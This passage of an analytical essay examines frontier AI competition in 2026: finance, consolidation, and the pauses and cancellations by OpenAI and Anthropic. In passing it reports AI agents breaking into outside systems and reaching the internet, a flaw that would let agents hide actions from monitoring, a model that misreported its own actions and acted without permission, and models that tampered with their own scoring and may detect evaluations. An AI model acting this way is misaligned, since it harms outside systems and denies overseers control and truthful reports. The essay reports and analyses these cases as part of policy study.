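But followers also limit how long a leader can profit from a new model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly token use in July, and that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model.

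If followers took $15 billion of the $60 billion margin in the example, the frontier would support three companies instead of four, and those three would have to keep improving their models to hold on to the rest. Cheap imitation can therefore reduce the number of leaders while increasing the pressure on them.

High costs also don't keep dangerous abilities limited to a few developers for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone can download that model, so a regulator that watched only the frontier developers would miss it. Leading developers could slow imitation by offering their best models only to selected customers, but fewer outsiders could then examine those models for faults.

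### Whether money is scarce

High costs restrain only developers that have trouble paying them. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, about $35 billion for chips and $15 billion for data centres. Investors agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

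But most lenders wanted more than Anthropic's promise to pay. Broadcom, which sells the chips, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Google gave similar support to the data centres that will house the chips. Investors lent another $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's backing, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Those investors are also repaid last if Anthropic defaults, so the missing guarantee explains only part of the higher rate.

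Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. That conclusion applies best to companies that large suppliers want as customers. A newcomer would need a supplier willing to give a similar guarantee, or an owner as rich as xAI's.

The stock market has also provided large sums. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each. Several of the seven sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so some of their money may come back to them as orders. Such deals help a developer grow, but they also tie its financial success to that of its suppliers.

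Investors bought shares in Anthropic's IPO but were nervous. Prospective buyers had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but by early November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI postponed its own listing, probably until 2027, after its AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

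The companies that build the data centres also show signs of strain. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew by 23%. On those trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, but Microsoft wouldn't until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

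All five companies were still profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares to keep spending. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. If investors lost patience, though, the weakest developers would probably lose their funding first. That would leave fewer competitors, but the remaining ones might hurry more as their own cash ran down.

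### Whether fewer rivals would be safer

Risk rises with the number of companies in most of the race models, but two companies still run a 53% risk of catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' abilities chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the nearest one, so two evenly matched companies could be more dangerous than five with one far ahead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best AI models were almost level in February 2026.

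Governments can also pay for a competitor that the market wouldn't support. If a state covered a fifth company's costs of $15 billion a year in the example, the four private companies would each lose $3 billion, and one might have to leave the market. The state-funded company could continue without making a profit. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that governments will want AI they control, and that the market will have many providers, more like an electricity grid than a monopoly search engine.

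A race between two states could be especially hard to restrain because no regulator has authority over both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in the United States or China might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

Consolidation also leaves part of the safety problem unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of the harm from AI may fall on people outside the company that develops it. A monopoly could develop AI more slowly without losing customers to a rival, but it still wouldn't have to pay for that harm.

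Concentration also has drawbacks. Vipra and Korinek list higher prices, greater inequality and more influence over regulators. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. In a later paper, they warn that whoever controlled AI able to do any mental work could gain unprecedented economic and political power. They see competition policy partly as a check on that power.

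Vipra and Korinek expect one or a few companies to lead, and they would regulate them somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, reliability, prices and access. They also want competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers. These aims conflict, because a company that can easily lose its lead is less able to take its time.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers work together on safety research while remaining competitors. They could learn from each other's tests without concentrating control in fewer companies. But each would still gain by launching first, unless they also agreed on when to release their models.

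## What companies have done when speed and safety conflicted

Until 2026, there were few known cases of a developer stopping work on a leading model for safety reasons. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described OpenAI's decision that August to hold back GPT-6 Astra as one of the first times a developer had done so publicly over security. Anthropic and Meta also reported delays that year.

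### Whether companies accept costly delays

| Developer | What stopped | Why | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | Many were faulty | About a month | Environments returned after a new check |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its agents had broken into outside systems | Two weeks | Training resumed under tighter controls |
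| Anthropic, after July | Higher-risk training environments | Its models had entered real systems during tests | Several weeks | Most resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A model had reached the internet | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal tests | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
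| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Pre-training of a new base model | Its protection against theft was too weak | More than a month | Pre-training started late |

When OpenAI announced its summer pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research, but gives no figure.

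OpenAI's sales give a rough idea of the cost. Its annualised revenue rose from about $40 billion in August to almost $50 billion in September, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. If Astra accounted for the whole increase, it brought in about $0.8 billion a month, and launching it two weeks late cost OpenAI about $0.4 billion before serving costs. The loss was smaller if the pause delayed the launch by less than two weeks, and larger if Astra's sales had further to grow.

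OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted Astra further on 7 August because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. A pause that covers one model delays work on that model, but the chips move to other research, some of which may also make AI more capable. The shutdown in July was more disruptive, and reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

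The September pause probably disrupted OpenAI's work more per day because it also covered internal use. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work at OpenAI for every workday of its research staff, though researchers could presumably fall back on weaker models. During the pause, OpenAI had agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and that OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified OpenAI's fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

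OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of how a company weighs speed against safety than a training pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and planned to sell it within weeks. In tests, the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

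OpenAI kept much of what it had paid for. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company planned to train the underlying model further. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. Customers got a new flagship on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

Between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook OpenAI's flagship on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's main index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra launched after the delay, it scored 62 on that index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

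Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its delays either. The late start to pre-training may have been the most expensive, because post-training can't begin without a base model. The company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. But it was short of chips for most of the year, so it could presumably use any chips idled by the delays to serve customers or run other experiments.

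Anthropic also delayed new products during a security drive that began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

Less is known about Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

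Enforcing safety rules can also reduce a company's sales. The Indian Express (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would lower its revenue. Some of these breaches may be purely commercial and harm nobody.

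These delays are evidence against the view that competition prevents developers from being cautious. They fit better with the view that liability and reputation restrain developers, because most of the delays followed an embarrassing failure. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

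Technical failures also explain some of the delays. A training environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring the model's answers, and a model can sometimes earn a high score by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's summer pause as a reaction to what its models were learning from such environments. A company would want to fix these environments even if it cared only about selling a reliable product, because a model that misreports its own work is hard to sell.

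The delays therefore happened mostly where safety and commercial interests overlapped. They were also short, and the published lengths range from 11 days to "more than a month". Nobody has yet seen a developer hold back a model for half a year while its rivals carried on. All of Anthropic's pauses came before it had public shareholders.

### Whether restraint depends on rivals

OpenAI slowed its AI training in August without waiting for its competitors, although Altman said the whole industry should coordinate on shared safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its training at around the same time. It is more likely that both companies were responding to similar accidents than that they were showing the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic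 to search its own records, and Anthropic stopped some of its work after finding incidents there.

September is a better test, because OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the Opus launch came shortly after Amodei called for slower releases. thezvi thought Opus 5.5 made Anthropic's models clearly the best available again. The fault at OpenAI gave Anthropic no safety reason to hold back its own models, but its launches show that a company that pauses alone risks losing ground to competitors.

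Anthropic and OpenAI have both written safety commitments that they can change in response to what rivals do. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. But it always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

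Anthropic removed its pause pledge in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others race. Gan's model partly supports this. In it, a company that almost stops on its own achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company.

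The new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic leads the frontier and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. This makes a pause much harder to trigger. Under such a rule, a company that trails its rivals has no duty to pause, and a leader loses that duty when a rival catches up. Which company leads also depends on the measure and the month. OpenAI's models topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026, while Claude Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's index in November.

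Competition may not be the only reason for the change. The person who led the rewrite also thought some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. The new policy added public safety goals that the company grades itself against, but missing a goal doesn't stop a release.

By the summer, many people inside the companies wanted a coordinated slowdown. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic then said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and that this would need governments as well as companies. In a September essay, Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating across the industry, and then between countries. Altman and Musk endorsed his call to slow down, according to CNA's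 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month, several of the companies signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit the pace of development.

Anthropic promises much less in its prospectus than the essay proposes. As thezvi reads it, the company commits to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but not to slowing down alone. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic gave investors the commercial reason in an earlier draft, saying it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive because new models bring in use and revenue. A company can consistently hold both positions if it believes that slowing down alone would lose it customers and achieve little.

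Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defines pacing more modestly, as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's August pause fits that definition and involved no agreement between companies.

Developers don't seem to need their rivals' cooperation to pause for a few weeks. For open-ended restraint, the record supports the view that competition erodes safety, because a company that built its reputation on caution gave up its main promise and cited its rivals as the reason. A company's public support for a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of what it would accept, because that support requires nothing of the company until the others agree and brings good publicity in the meantime.

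### How much goes to safety

Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The most direct figures come from Anthropic's September blog post. In a sample week in July, safety work used 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

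If the 6% applied to everything Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, it would come to about $360 million. That would be roughly 4% of the company's total compute bill, close to the 5% that Gan assumes in his model. But a single week may not be typical, and the categories in the blog post may not match those in the accounts.

Other published figures measure different things:

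| Developer | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% | Safety's share of computing for AI research and development, in one week |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | About 150 engineers | Product staff moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy |
| Anthropic, various dates | About 1% to 5% | The cost of classifiers relative to serving, for some models |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | The extra computing needed to monitor a model, relative to the work it monitors |
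| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | A promised share of the computing it had secured by then |

The two 20% figures are hardly comparable. OpenAI's figure is the extra computing that monitoring adds to the work it monitors. If that work used a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring would add 2% to the total. The companies also have no shared definition of safety work. One might count training a model to follow instructions, or protecting its parameters from theft, while another counts only research into future dangers. The share of staff working on safety is a poor guide to the share of computing used for it, and money spent on safety in one month may only bring forward work the company would have done later anyway.

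OpenAI made its 2023 pledge to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people, a problem it called superalignment. The company was to provide the computing over four years. In May 2024, less than a year later, it dissolved the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Folha de S.Paulo's *OpenAI começa a treinar o próximo modelo de IA* (2024) reports that OpenAI also announced a new safety committee that month, led by Altman and three other board members, as it began training its next model.

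Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computing, because the amount was fixed at a fifth of the 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, that amount is less than 1% of the 2026 level.

Staff changes are also hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told reporters that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety systems. Several senior people had recently left, including Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke. Their departures don't show how many people still work on safety or how much computing power those people get.

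The published figures therefore can't show whether competition has reduced safety investment, because no developer has published comparable figures over several years. This lack of data weakens the case that markets reward safety, since customers and investors can't reward spending they can't see. Anthropic's statement that the returns are unclear also fits poorly with Amodei's argument that safety helps to sell models. However, lawyers write a prospectus partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so its wording tends to be more pessimistic than the executives' own views.

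### Whether testing time has shrunk

People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that some testers now had days to examine a model instead of months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Outside testers had longer with an earlier model, according to OpenAI's own safety report on o1, its first series of reasoning models. The report dates their access from early August to mid-September 2024, or about six weeks. They tested several versions of the model at different stages of training, so they may have had much less time with the one that OpenAI released.

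Competition has sped up some launches. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and Altman moved teams from other projects to work on OpenAI's models. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* describes the release that followed, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Adding staff can shorten development without shortening testing, and no published account shows whether OpenAI dropped any tests. Altman later said Gemini 3 had affected the company's results "less than feared".

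Anthropic has admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing new training environments faster than its systems could vet them. The checks that fell behind were on these environments, not on finished models. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this can teach a model to hide its thinking. During the month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Even then, some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

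This backlog arose because development sped up and the checks didn't keep pace, which could happen without anyone at Anthropic cutting the time for checks. It fits the race models' prediction that developers will put too few resources into safety relative to speed. But poor planning or messy software, which Anthropic also blames, could cause the same backlog even if the company had no rivals.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. The new model reached the company's "critical" level for cyber risk and was its first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. If it started work on the replacement only after the cancellation, it had seven weeks for both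 training and testing.

Seven weeks may be enough if automated tests now do in hours what took people weeks, and a model that builds on an earlier one may need less new testing. But more capable models need harder tests. Anthropic warns investors that its models may detect that they are being evaluated, which limits what the tests can show. More automated tests of the same kind won't solve this, but outside experts with more time might find another way to examine the model.

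The evidence weakly supports the view that competition reduces testing time. The report of a sharp cut relies on unnamed sources, and no developer publishes the hours it spends testing each model. In September, OpenAI did have enough testing time to find the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.
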